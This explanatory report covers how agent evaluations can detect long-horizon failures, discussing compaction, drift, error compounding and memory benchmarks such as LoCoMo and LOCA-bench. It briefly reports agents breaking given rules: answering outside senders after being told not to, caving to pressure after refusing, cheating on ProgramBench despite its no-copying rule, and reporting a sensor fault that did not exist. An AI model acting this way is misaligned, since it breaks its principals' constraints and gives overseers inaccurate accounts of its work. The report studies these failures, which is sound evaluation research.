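# Task length and the ability of agent evaluations to detect long-horizon failures

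## Why a test may be unable to show a failure

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. People use agents to fix bugs in code, search the web for obscure facts or work through a mailbox. In an agent evaluation, a tester gives the agent a task, lets it work and scores the result. Developers and outside evaluators rely on these scores to judge whether an agent can handle longer jobs. Some failures appear only late in a long run, and only because of what happened earlier in it. If the tasks end too soon, or if nothing in them depends on the early part of the run, an agent prone to such failures can score as well as one that is not.

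### How one run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, handles a user's instruction, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold, the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and the rules for managing context), combines the instruction with a description of the available tools and sends the text to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies with a final message.

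The text therefore grows with every step, but a model can take only a limited amount into account at one time. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the window. Before that happens, the scaffold usually replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. This is called context compaction, and it usually starts when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The model doesn't receive the discarded information in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Some agents also write notes to files outside the window and read them back later. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends such notes for long tasks, and warns that overly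 aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

When the agent stops, a verifier decides whether the run succeeded. The verifier may be a program, a set of tests, another model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a successful booking. The verifier should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Most verifiers for coding tasks also check the final state, but a check of the final state alone can miss a rule that the agent broke earlier in the run.

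### Context loss, memory error and drift

Context loss is a failure to use information from earlier in the run, whether or not it is still in the context window. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that filters for new goods at the start and then, after a long stretch of navigation, puts a "renewed" item in the basket, even though the new-only condition is still in its context.

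In a memory error, the agent uses a wrong record of the past. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found summaries in *CompAct-Bench* that presented tentative evidence as settled conclusions, after which the agent sometimes stopped work too early.

Drift is a gradual departure of an agent's actions from the goal or constraints it was given. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent refused a request several times but eventually complied under sustained emotional pressure. The line between drift and other categories, such as forgetting, is not sharp. Another agent was told never to answer outside senders, handled hundreds of turns of internal mail, and then answered a polite outside inquiry. Wang and colleagues class this as forgetting, but someone who saw only the agent's actions might well call it drift.

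Each of these failures needs something from the task before it can occur.

A task can reveal context loss only if a later step depends on an earlier fact, enough material comes between them to push the fact far back in the context window or out of it, and the agent has no easy way to find the fact again. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a tool reports coin tosses one at a time to an agent whose summaries have a fixed maximum size. The agent must eventually lose some of the outcomes. A question about all the tosses would expose the loss, but a request for one more toss would not. The paper also distinguishes needing the history from needing a long context, since an agent could in principle look up an old toss in a saved log.

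The results of Chen and colleagues show how much the third condition matters. They took tasks that an agent had already solved, stopped each run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its size, and let the agent continue from there. As the interruption came later, success on web-search tasks fell from 52.9% to 42.6% and then 34.6%. On coding tasks it rose from 64.0% to 72.7% and then 86.1%, although the history to compress grew in both domains. This is probably because a search agent's evidence exists mostly in its history, while a coding agent's edits are already in the repository.

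They checked this by restarting the coding agent with only the half-finished repository, without the history or a summary. At the quarter mark it still solved 66.7% of the tasks, slightly more than with a summary. A coding task interrupted at that point can hardly reveal context loss, because the agent barely needs the context. Later in the run the summary did help. At the halfway mark the agent solved 72.7% of the tasks with it and 58.1% without it, so the files replace only part of what the history holds. Comparisons between the three stopping points need caution because each task appeared at only one of them, so the groups contained different tasks, although their run lengths were similar.

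A memory error requires an agent to write down or summarise something, then rely on that record without checking the original. This is unlikely in a run that fits comfortably in the context window and uses no notes. Drift requires a constraint that applies over many steps and something that makes departing from it attractive, such as an insistent user or a shortcut. A test that only asks an agent to sort one list meets neither condition, so it can't show drift.

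### What "length" can mean

Longer tasks do not necessarily supply all of these conditions, because "long" refers to several quantities. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that these quantities often rise together but need not.

| Quantity | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | The time a skilled person needs for the task | Two one-hour tasks can have very different structures |
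| Intrinsic horizon | The smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent needs | Someone must supply an expert solution or a formal specification |
| Agent steps | The actions a particular agent takes | Repeated failed attempts inflate it |
| Tokens of history | The text that piles up during the run | One long printout can outweigh many careful steps |
| Number of stages | The parts of the task that a verifier can check separately | It depends on how the tester divides the task |
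| Dependency depth | The stages on the longest chain in which each builds on the one before | It also depends on the division, and it leaves out the amount of text |

Wang and colleagues give the example of buying wireless headphones for under $200, which has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. If an agent spends 50 actions failing at one part of a simple task, the transcript is long but the task is still short. A long task can also produce a short transcript, since a single shell command can change hundreds of files.

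A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which its estimated success rate is 50% (or another stated level). This gives a useful sense of the scale of work an agent can do, but it does not show whether the agent failed because it lost track of something, because there were more steps to get right, or because one step was beyond it.

Peng and colleagues contrast two programming jobs. In the first, an agent makes a hundred independent renames in a codebase, so the job has a hundred stages but a dependency depth of one. In the second, the agent migrates an application in four stages, and the depth is four because each stage depends on the one before it: the agent changes the database schema, then the storage code that uses the schema, then the API (the interface through which other programs reach the data), then the client program that calls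 the API.

The hundred renames may generate a lot of history, but the ninetieth does not depend on the tenth. An agent could lose all record of its earlier renames and still do the next one correctly, provided it keeps the original instruction. The renames are not fully independent in practice, because they share one context window and early clutter can affect later steps. In the migration, a wrong field name in the schema can spoil all three later stages, but the whole run might occupy only a small part of the window. The migration therefore tests whether later work is consistent with earlier work, but it may never test whether the agent can keep working correctly after compaction. Testing both requires a long series of dependent steps with a lot of material between them.

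### Error compounding

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the task needs all *n* steps. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ

If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.99, an agent completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks. Its success rate drops below one half at 69 steps, or at 693 steps if its accuracy per step is 99.9%. Error compounding is this fall in success from needing more steps to succeed, even when no step becomes harder. A long-horizon failure is one that becomes more likely because of what came earlier in the run, beyond the effect of having more steps to get right.

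The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, so the last step is no harder than the first. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that agents can't recover, so one mistake fails the task. Real agents violate all three assumptions. Some violations make the success rate higher than the formula predicts, and others make it lower.

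Recovery raises success above *p*ⁿ. For example, a coding agent may run its tests, find a broken edit and repair it. Variation between tasks can also raise success above *p*ⁿ. If the agent never gets a step wrong in half the tasks and gets 98% of steps right in the other half, its average accuracy is 99%, but its success rate over 100 steps is 57% rather than 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Declining accuracy lowers success. An agent with 99% accuracy on the first fifty steps and 98% on the next fifty gets all 100 steps right 22% of the time.

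An agent with a constant accuracy of 98.5% would also score 22% over those 100 steps. A success rate measured at only one length therefore cannot distinguish an agent that deteriorates during the run from one that is slightly less accurate throughout. This seems to be the main reason why worse performance on longer tasks is weak evidence for context loss or drift.

Peng and colleagues therefore treat *p*ⁿ as a null model, a prediction to compare results against, without claiming that agents behave this way. In their example, an agent completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time when it starts each one separately. Compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four together 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, the gap needs an explanation. They call the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate the horizon residual. Measuring each repair separately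 matters because longer tasks may contain harder steps, which would lower the score even if earlier steps had no effect on later ones.

### Ceilings, floors, power and baselines

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that real differences no longer show. If two agents pass 99% of a set of short tasks, their scores provide almost no information about which would do better on long ones. High scores are fine for some purposes. For example, Anthropic wants a pass rate near 100% on tests that check whether an agent has become worse at things it could already do.

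A floor effect is the same problem at scores near zero. If an agent already fails nearly every task, its score can barely drop when it also forgets an instruction. Anthropic adds that when a capable model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken. A tester can look for such faults by running a control agent, which has a known defect or does nothing, and checking that it gets the score it should.

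Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Agents' results vary from run to run, so small tests often miss real differences. If two agents have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each makes ten independent attempts, the weaker agent will tie or come out ahead in about four out of ten such comparisons.

A baseline is a reference result against which an agent's score is compared, such as the score of a human, of a simpler system, or of the same agent on separate stages. Choosing one takes care. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent had solved in three runs out of three, and found that average success after compaction was 56.7%. The true effect of compaction is probably somewhat smaller than this 43-point drop from a perfect score, for two reasons. First, an agent with a 75% chance of solving a task will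 pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time, so the screening probably let through some tasks that the agent would sometimes fail even without compaction. Second, the agent had no more actions left after the interruption than the original successful run had used. The screening reduces the first problem, as intended, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Three ways a test can fail to inform

Salle and colleagues ran several models on long tasks and varied when compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Earlier compaction means more summaries in a run and more chances to lose information. Their results include an example of each way a test can miss a failure.

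A test may be unable to show a failure because the failure cannot occur under the test's conditions. In one set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's message history grew so slowly that few of its runs reached compaction. Its scores were consistent across the settings, but this is hardly evidence that the model copes well with compaction, and the paper treats the result as uninformative.

A failure may occur without changing the score. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and an executable copy. The three rules are that it must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must produce an original implementation. When the agent's context was compacted into summaries, the first summary omitted about one of these rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. The score, which is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, barely changed with the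 timing of compaction. The agent could recover its progress by re-reading its own files, but the rules appeared only in the prompt, and the tests did not check them. In a sample of real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of users' feature requirements but 36% of their instructions about how to work. These results do not prove that the missing rules caused cheating on ProgramBench, because the cheating that did occur began before the first compaction.

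A test may also miss a failure that changes the score by less than the noise. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. With two runs per task and setting, the margins of uncertainty were wide and overlapped at every compaction point for every model, so the results were reported as inconclusive. A moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. A large effect can show up even in a small sample. In two runs on each of three papers from PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

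## Memory tests whose history fits in the context window: LoCoMo and its successors

A memory test gives a system a record of past conversations and then asks questions about it. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, one of the best-known memory tests, when similar tests covered no more than five chat sessions. Companies that sell memory systems for agents still advertise their LoCoMo scores in 2026. But a current model can read a whole LoCoMo conversation at once, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can handle a history too long for its context window.

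### The conversations and their length

According to Snap Research's project page, two language models generated LoCoMo's conversations by playing two people, each with a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events. For example, one character gets a dog and later arranges a playdate with a neighbour's dog. The models chatted over many sessions, using a memory module to refer back to earlier ones. Human annotators then filtered and edited the text for consistency.

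The questions come in five types. Single-hop questions require one fact, and multi-hop questions require combining facts from several sessions. Temporal questions concern dates and the order of events, and a fourth type also requires general knowledge. Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, and the system should recognise this. LoCoMo also includes two tasks that the vendors' scores below do not cover: summarising the events of a conversation and continuing a dialogue that contains images.

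Published figures for the average length of a LoCoMo conversation range from 9,000 to 26,000 tokens. The preprint by Maharana and colleagues (February 2024) gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, while their conference version that August gives 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. *AMA* (2026) describes ten conversations with an average of 27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns each, or about 590 turns, and 16,600 tokens, which matches the August version. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, also used ten conversations of about 600 turns but counted 26,000 tokens. The text is probably the same, and the difference may come from the tokenizer or from whether the count includes dates, speaker names and image captions.

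Even 26,000 tokens fill only about a fifth of a 128,000-token window, so an agent that reads the whole conversation never has to cut or summarise anything. It can't lose a fact that way or be misled by a faulty note, but it can still overlook a fact in its window. LoCoMo can therefore show this kind of context loss in such an agent, but not the kind that compaction causes.

### What happens without a memory system

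Because the history fits in the context window, a tester can run a full-context baseline, which gives the model the entire history with each question and uses no memory system. If a memory system scores below this baseline, it has probably lost something the model could have used.

Chhikara and colleagues compared this baseline with their company's product, Mem0. In Mem0, a language model extracts facts worth keeping from each new pair of messages. The model compares each fact with the ten most similar stored memories and decides whether to add it, merge it into an existing memory, delete a memory that it contradicts, or change nothing. When a question arrives, the system retrieves relevant memories and passes only those to the model. A second version also stores relations between people, places and events as a graph.

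The researchers compared these with other memory products and with plain retrieval, which splits the transcript into chunks and fetches those most similar to the question. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. All figures below, including those for competitors, come from Mem0.

| System | Tokens supplied per question | Judged correct | Response time, 95th percentile |
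|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% | 17.1 s |
| Mem0 with graph | 3,616 | 68.4% | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% | 1.4 s |
| Zep | 3,911 | 66.0% | 2.9 s |
| Best plain retrieval | up to 512 | 61.0% | 1.9 s |
| LangMem | 127 | 58.1% | 60.4 s |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | 4,437 | 52.9% | 0.9 s |

The model without a memory system got the highest score. Chhikara and colleagues acknowledge this but reasonably argue that their product offers a better trade-off, since it supplies about a fifteenth as much text and responds much faster. They also claim that memory systems perform just as well however long the conversation becomes, but LoCoMo can hardly test this because its conversations are short.

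Plain retrieval scored 61.0% with two chunks of 256 tokens and 60.5% with two chunks of 8,192 tokens, which cover more than half of an average conversation. The team didn't try three or more chunks because these could cover the whole conversation. A few well-chosen sentences seem to be enough for many of the questions.

The paper's breakdown by question type is harder to use, because its labels conflict with those in *AMA*, which counts 841 single-hop, 282 multi-hop, 321 temporal and 96 open-domain questions. Weighting Mem0's published scores by these counts gives an average of 62.1%, well below the 66.9% in the table. The average matches the table if the 841 questions are those Chhikara and colleagues call open-domain, the 282 are their single-hop questions and the 96 are their multi-hop questions. The same relabeling also reproduces the overall scores of Zep and of Mem0's graph version.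 One of the two papers therefore seems to have mislabeled the question types, and claims about which product is best at which type are unreliable until someone checks the labels against the data. If *AMA*'s labels are correct, more than half of the test questions need only one fact from one place.

### The vendors' dispute

Zep objected to the score that its competitor Mem0 had given it. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* claims 75.14% for its own product, after correcting a mistake in an earlier calculation, and a relative lead of 10% over Mem0, whose best published score is 6.7 percentage points lower. According to a page titled *LoCoMo* from Hebb Mind, another competitor, Zep also pointed out that the full-context baseline had beaten Mem0's best version, and Mem0 replied that Zep had misconfigured its system.

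Zep's corrected score is only 2.2 points above the 72.9% that Mem0 measured for the full-context baseline, which uses no memory system. The two figures come from different set-ups, so comparing them can't show whether Zep's product improves accuracy. That would require running both with the same model, prompts and judge.

The advertised scores have risen since then. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0, while Mem0 claims 92.5% for itself. Hebb Mind disputes the 91.6% figure and says that Mem0's public test code does not reproduce it.

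Scores at this level may leave little room for real differences. Hebb Mind cites an audit that found about 99 wrong or misattributed reference answers in LoCoMo, and a judge that accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. If all 99 are among the 1,540 questions that vendors normally use, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 93.6% with a judge that strictly followed the references. These are a competitor's claims about someone else's audit and need checking. But if they are roughly right, a three-point gap between scores above 90% is a poor reason to prefer one memory system to another.

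### A ladder of baselines

The full-context baseline is more useful alongside three other reference runs. In each, the tester keeps the model, questions and verifier the same and changes only what the model can see. The following scores are invented for a 200-question test.

| What the model sees besides the question | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20% |
| The most recent session | 70 | 35% |
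| What the memory system retrieves | 136 | 68% |
| The whole history | 150 | 75% |
| Only the passages that contain the evidence | 170 | 85% |

With no history, the model gets 40 questions right. It may have guessed, known the answers from training or inferred them from the wording, so correct answers to these questions are poor evidence of memory. Giving the model the most recent session adds 30 correct answers, and giving it the whole history adds another 80. The last 80 matter most for detecting context loss because they show how much the score depends on older material. If that gain were close to zero, an agent that had forgotten everything before the last session would score about as well as one that remembered it all.

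Giving the model only the relevant passages raises its score from 150 to 170. The model already had the evidence for the extra 20 questions in its context window but failed to use it when other text surrounded it. The remaining 30 errors have other causes, such as faulty reasoning, a poor choice of passages or a wrong reference answer, and a better memory system probably wouldn't fix them.

The memory system answers 136 questions correctly, 96 more than the model does with no history. Giving the model the whole history adds 110 correct answers, so the system keeps most of the benefit. The net loss of 14 can result from larger changes in both directions, though. Suppose the system misses 25 of the 150 questions that the model could answer from the whole history, but correctly answers 11 of the other 50. The tester should check the 25 for facts that the system failed to store, failed to retrieve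 or recorded wrongly. The 11 suggest that a shorter record sometimes helps. Some answers would change between two runs of the same system anyway, so the tester needs to repeat each run before drawing firm conclusions from individual questions.

Chhikara and colleagues compared Mem0 with a model given the whole conversation history, but not with one given only the question or only recent sessions. Their comparison shows that Mem0 did worse than the model with the full transcript, but not how many of Mem0's correct answers needed memory.

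Adding a plain search of the saved transcript to the ladder separates the value of a product's special way of storing memories from the value of being able to look things up at all. In Mem0's tests, the best plain retrieval scored about six points below the basic product. That result may understate what simple tools can do, because the retrieval ran only once per question, while an agent with a search command could read the first results and search again.

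*LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on histories of three lengths, according to *Context as an Environment* (2026). The shortest contains only the sessions with the evidence, the next has about 50 sessions (115,000 tokens) per question, and the longest has about 500 (1.5 million tokens). A drop in score from the evidence-only setting to the 50-session setting measures how much performance suffers when the system has to find the evidence among distractors. In the longest setting, a system whose context window holds a million tokens or fewer has to select from the history or compress it.

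*LongMemEval* covers extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, and abstaining when the history contains no answer. Testers should score abstention separately. An agent that has lost all its memory can get every abstention question right by saying it doesn't know, so a combined score would partly reward the failure the test is meant to detect.

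Once a history is too long for the context window, testers can no longer run the model on all of it, and they replace that run in different ways. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory for agents' past runs, the baseline keeps the beginning and end of an oversized history and discards the middle. Qwen3 32B has a window of 32,768 tokens, and the baseline reserves about 4,000 of them for the answer, so a 100,000-token history would lose about 71% of its text. At that length, a memory system only has to beat a model that was not given most of the history, which is much easier than beating the full-context result on LoCoMo.

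### MemoryAgentBench: longer histories and separate skills

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, argue that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to challenge current models. Their test, MemoryAgentBench, has 2,071 questions on histories that mostly run from 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. It also gives the agent the history in chunks, in order, so the agent builds up its memory as it goes. This is closer to a long run, where an agent has to write its notes before it knows which details will matter.

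The test separates four skills.

- Accurate retrieval is finding the right passage. In one task the agent reads a novel and then, given up to five earlier events, chooses the correct next event from a list.
- Test-time learning is picking up a new skill from the history. For example, the agent sees labelled requests from bank customers and must then label new ones.
- Long-range understanding means combining information from the whole text, as in summarising a novel or answering questions about a detective story.
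- Selective forgetting is replacing outdated information. The agent reads a long list of facts in which later statements contradict earlier ones, and it must answer from the later ones.

The selective-forgetting task can expose memory errors, since an agent that stored both versions of a fact but lost their order may answer with the outdated one. The task also makes lucky guesses less likely, because the earlier statement is true in the real world and the later one is an invented change. A model with no history would tend to give the real-world answer, which the test counts as wrong. The drawback is that a wrong answer could mean either that the agent failed to update its memory or that it trusted its training over what it had just read.

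Hu and colleagues tested agents that keep the history in the context window, agents that retrieve passages from it, and agents that manage an external memory through repeated searching and reflection. No type of agent mastered all four skills. Results for the agents that rely on the window need careful interpretation, because these agents keep only the most recent text when the history is too long. The novel task averages 534,000 tokens, so an agent with a 128,000-token window keeps about the last quarter of the text. The same agent would be the full-context baseline on LoCoMo, but here it corresponds to the "recent history" run.

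To avoid rebuilding an agent's memory for every question, Hu and colleagues also merged *LongMemEval*'s chats into five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens and asked 300 questions about them. The 300 results are not independent, because an agent's poor handling of one dialogue can affect about 60 questions.

### AgentLongBench: questions about an agent's log

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on logs of an agent's work instead of conversations. The agent must identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round it queries a search tool for candidates and makes a guess, and the game's feedback shows which attributes of the guess are right and whether its numerical values are too high or too low. A rule-based simulator plays the agent and is designed to drop old clues at times, which makes its searches less efficient and more like those of a real agent. Fang and colleagues cut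 the logs to lengths between 32,000 and 4 million tokens, though the main results go up to only 2 million. They then asked models questions about the logs, such as whether an item appeared in the search results of two particular rounds.

Accuracy fell as the logs grew. Grok-4.1 kept an average score above 50 up to 2 million tokens, but at 1 million Gemini-2.5-Flash was below 40, GPT-4.1 was below 30, and the open-weight models scored close to zero. These models are no longer the strongest available, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Comparisons between logs of the same length are more useful.

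Each log exists in two formats. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the candidates that meet all conditions, so filling the log takes hundreds of rounds. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for every condition, so the same number of tokens covers far fewer rounds. For each question, Fang and colleagues also calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and assemble the evidence. GPT-4.1 had the following results on logs of 128,000 tokens.

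| Format | Question concerns | Tokens needed for the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Replies to guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Replies to guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranges from 25% to 68% across the four rows, although the total length is the same. Saying that a model "handles 128,000 tokens" therefore means little without specifying the kind of question. Fang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of text that holds the evidence, and the order of the rows fits this. But four averages can't establish it, since the questions also differ in other ways. One question asks how often an attribute value appeared in the replies across all rounds. A log with fewer rounds has fewer replies to count, so this question would be easier even for a model that overlooked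 nothing. Part of the gap between 68% and 47% may therefore be ordinary error compounding.

Another variation replaced all names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". GPT-4.1 had identified the hidden creature in roughly 30 to 40% of the shorter logs, but with codes nearly every model dropped to almost zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon. This seems likely, although similar codes may also be harder to tell apart. The result is a reason to check for prior knowledge in any memory test that uses familiar material.

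Specialised memory systems did not help here either. Fang and colleagues combined Qwen3-30B separately with Mem0, two other memory systems and plain retrieval, and the model alone did better at most lengths. They suggest that structured search results confuse tools built to extract facts from text, and that losing any information hurts performance on a puzzle in which every clue counts. They used each system's default settings, with five retrieved chunks per question, so adapting the systems might improve the results. Individual results are also noisy, because most tasks had about 25 questions per length and configuration, and one had only six.

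### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Models in AgentLongBench answer questions about a game log that another program produced, just as models on LoCoMo answer questions about other people's conversations. They do not play the game themselves. It is uncertain whether this predicts how an agent uses its own history, and there are reasons to expect an agent to do better with its own history as well as reasons to expect it to do worse.

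An agent that is asked a question learns from it that something in its history matters and roughly what to look for. During a task, the agent has to notice this itself. The shopping agent that chose a "renewed" item might well have answered correctly if someone had asked which condition applied. An agent can also act well without being able to answer. A quiz about a coding agent's earlier edits could expose forgetting that doesn't affect the work, because the edits are still in the files.

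*Locomo-Plus* (2026) offers some evidence that models can recall information from a conversation better than they can use it. It adds cases that test whether a reply is consistent with constraints from earlier in the conversation. With 100 cases of each kind, recall of simple facts stayed stable as the dialogues grew longer, while consistency with earlier constraints fell sharply. A test limited to factual questions would have missed this decline. But replying in a conversation is very different from working through tools, and the two kinds of case may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory.

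*Context as an Environment* evaluates a single system, Scroll, on both answering questions about a history and acting in an environment. It uses *LongMemEval* and another set of questions about histories of up to 10 million tokens, along with LOCA-bench, in which an agent must act while the information in its environment grows. These tests can show whether one design can do both, but not whether answering predicts acting, because the histories and tasks differ between them.

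A direct comparison would test recall and action on the same history. A tester could pause an agent just before a step that depends on an early fact and make two copies of the run. The tester would then ask one copy about the fact and let the other continue. Over many runs, this would show how often agents can state a constraint but still violate it. Separate copies are needed because the question would remind the agent of the fact.

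## Lengthening the same task under control: LOCA-bench and HORIZON

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length, so a lower score on them is hard to attribute to length alone. Lengthening the same task in steps gives a cleaner comparison. LOCA-bench (February 2026) does this by giving the agent more material to read, and HORIZON (April 2026) does it by requiring more actions.

### How LOCA-bench enlarges a task

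*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 tasks from Toolathlon, an existing agent benchmark. In one, the agent must find all of a student's final exams and list them in a spreadsheet, sorted by start time. The details are split between emails and announcements on Canvas, a website for managing courses. A program generates both from handwritten templates. The tester chooses the number of courses, the number of exceptions (such as courses with no exam), how much of the exam information appears only in emails, and how much irrelevant text to add. The agent works with local imitations of Canvas, email and other services, which offer the same tools as the real ones.

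A script measures the size of an environment by calling the tools and collecting all the output an agent would need to read. The number of tokens in that output is the environment description length. It takes seven values from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, while the instruction to the agent stays the same. Each task has five versions at each length, so a model makes 75 runs per length. A run passes only if the final state of the environment matches the correct one.

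Seven models ran in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold dropped the oldest text. The table shows the pass rate at each environment length (in thousands of tokens).

| Model | Context window | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 200 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
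| GPT-5.2-Medium | 400 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,050 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 260 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

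Every model lost between 47 and 81 points from the shortest environment to the longest, and the ranking changed. DeepSeek was almost 7 points ahead of GPT-5.2 at 8,000 tokens and 28 points behind at 96,000. Claude led GPT-5.2 by 24 points at the shortest length but trailed it at the two longest. A test with only short environments would therefore be a poor guide to choosing among these models for long tasks. The 68.1% average that Zeng and colleagues report for Claude leaves out the longest environment. Its average over all seven lengths is 60.5%.

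Newer models do better. MiniMax used the official code to run M3, its model with a million-token context window, on the 256,000-token environments. LLM Stats' *LOCA-Bench (256k)* lists a score of 49.3%, more than twice the best result in the table, though MiniMax reported this figure itself.

### What grows besides the context

The design holds the instruction constant, but at least three things change as the environment grows, and only some of them involve long-horizon failures.

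One is whether the run still fits in the context window. DeepSeek's accuracy fell most steeply between 64,000 and 96,000 tokens, when its average run grew from 130,000 to 254,000 tokens, exceeding the model's limit of 130,000. From then on, the scaffold was deleting what the agent had read. But truncation can't explain the whole decline, because Gemini's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.3% even though its average run never exceeded 142,000 tokens, a small part of its window.

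The amount of work also grows, because more courses mean more exams to match and more rows to write. In another task, the agent must find all products in an online store that meet certain criteria, and the tool returns at most 100 products per page. A small store needs only one call, but a store with more than 200 products needs at least three. The larger version therefore has a longer intrinsic horizon, although the instruction is the same.

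Whether GPT-5.2's drop in success is larger or smaller than error compounding predicts depends on what counts as a step, and LOCA-bench does not settle this. GPT-5.2 averaged 23.8 tool calls per run in the smallest environments and 42.4 in the largest. If each call were equally likely to go wrong in both, its success rate would fall from 72% to about 56%. The observed rate was 21.3%, so extra calls alone don't explain the drop. But the largest environment also contains 32 times as much text. If every stretch of text brought its own independent chance of a mistake, success would fall to 0.72³², which is practically zero and far below the observed rate. Neither calculation is realistic, because an agent that processes records with a program can handle a thousand as reliably as ten, and an agent that gives up early makes fewer calls than the task needs.

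The third change is that agents give up early. GPT-5.2 made between 42 and 48 calls per run at 96,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, although the environment nearly tripled in size. In the store task, one agent fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped. Zeng and colleagues say the growing context makes agents "impatient". They may be right, but an agent that never looks beyond the first page would show the same pattern. This habit does no harm in a small store, so a test there can't reveal it. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by shrinking the page size in a small store, so that the agent has to fetch more than one page while its context is still short.

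Other runs are better evidence of context loss or memory errors. An agent analysing factory sensors retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61, then wrote 2.46 into its code and reported a fault that didn't exist. Another had to add results to a table without changing the column names, but it replaced "A_conversion %" with "A_conversion_pct". The run printed by Zeng and colleagues shows this agent opening the existing file, so it had apparently seen the right names, although they write that it never inspected the file. These are single examples, and there is no count of how often each kind of failure occurred at each length.

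### Context-management strategies

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether better context handling helps, but only at 128,000 tokens. The first row below gives the plain agent's scores.

| Strategy | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2-Medium | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 38.7 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 24.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 28.0 | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Context compaction | 24.0 | 36.0 | 13.3 |
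| Tell the model how much room is left | 33.3 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Let the model keep memory files | 30.7 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 30.7 | 49.3 | 24.0 |

Each score comes from 75 runs, so one run changes it by 1.3 points. GPT-5.2's apparent loss from compaction is a difference of two runs, which is well within the noise.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the more advanced methods in the last three rows beat simple deletion. But for Gemini and GPT-5.2, the scaffold deleted or summarised text only after the history reached 200,000 tokens, and their runs without any strategy averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens. In many runs the scaffold probably never did either, so the small differences are weak evidence about what these methods can do. DeepSeek is a fairer test because its threshold was 100,000 tokens and its runs averaged 191,000. The three methods gained only one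 to three points with DeepSeek.

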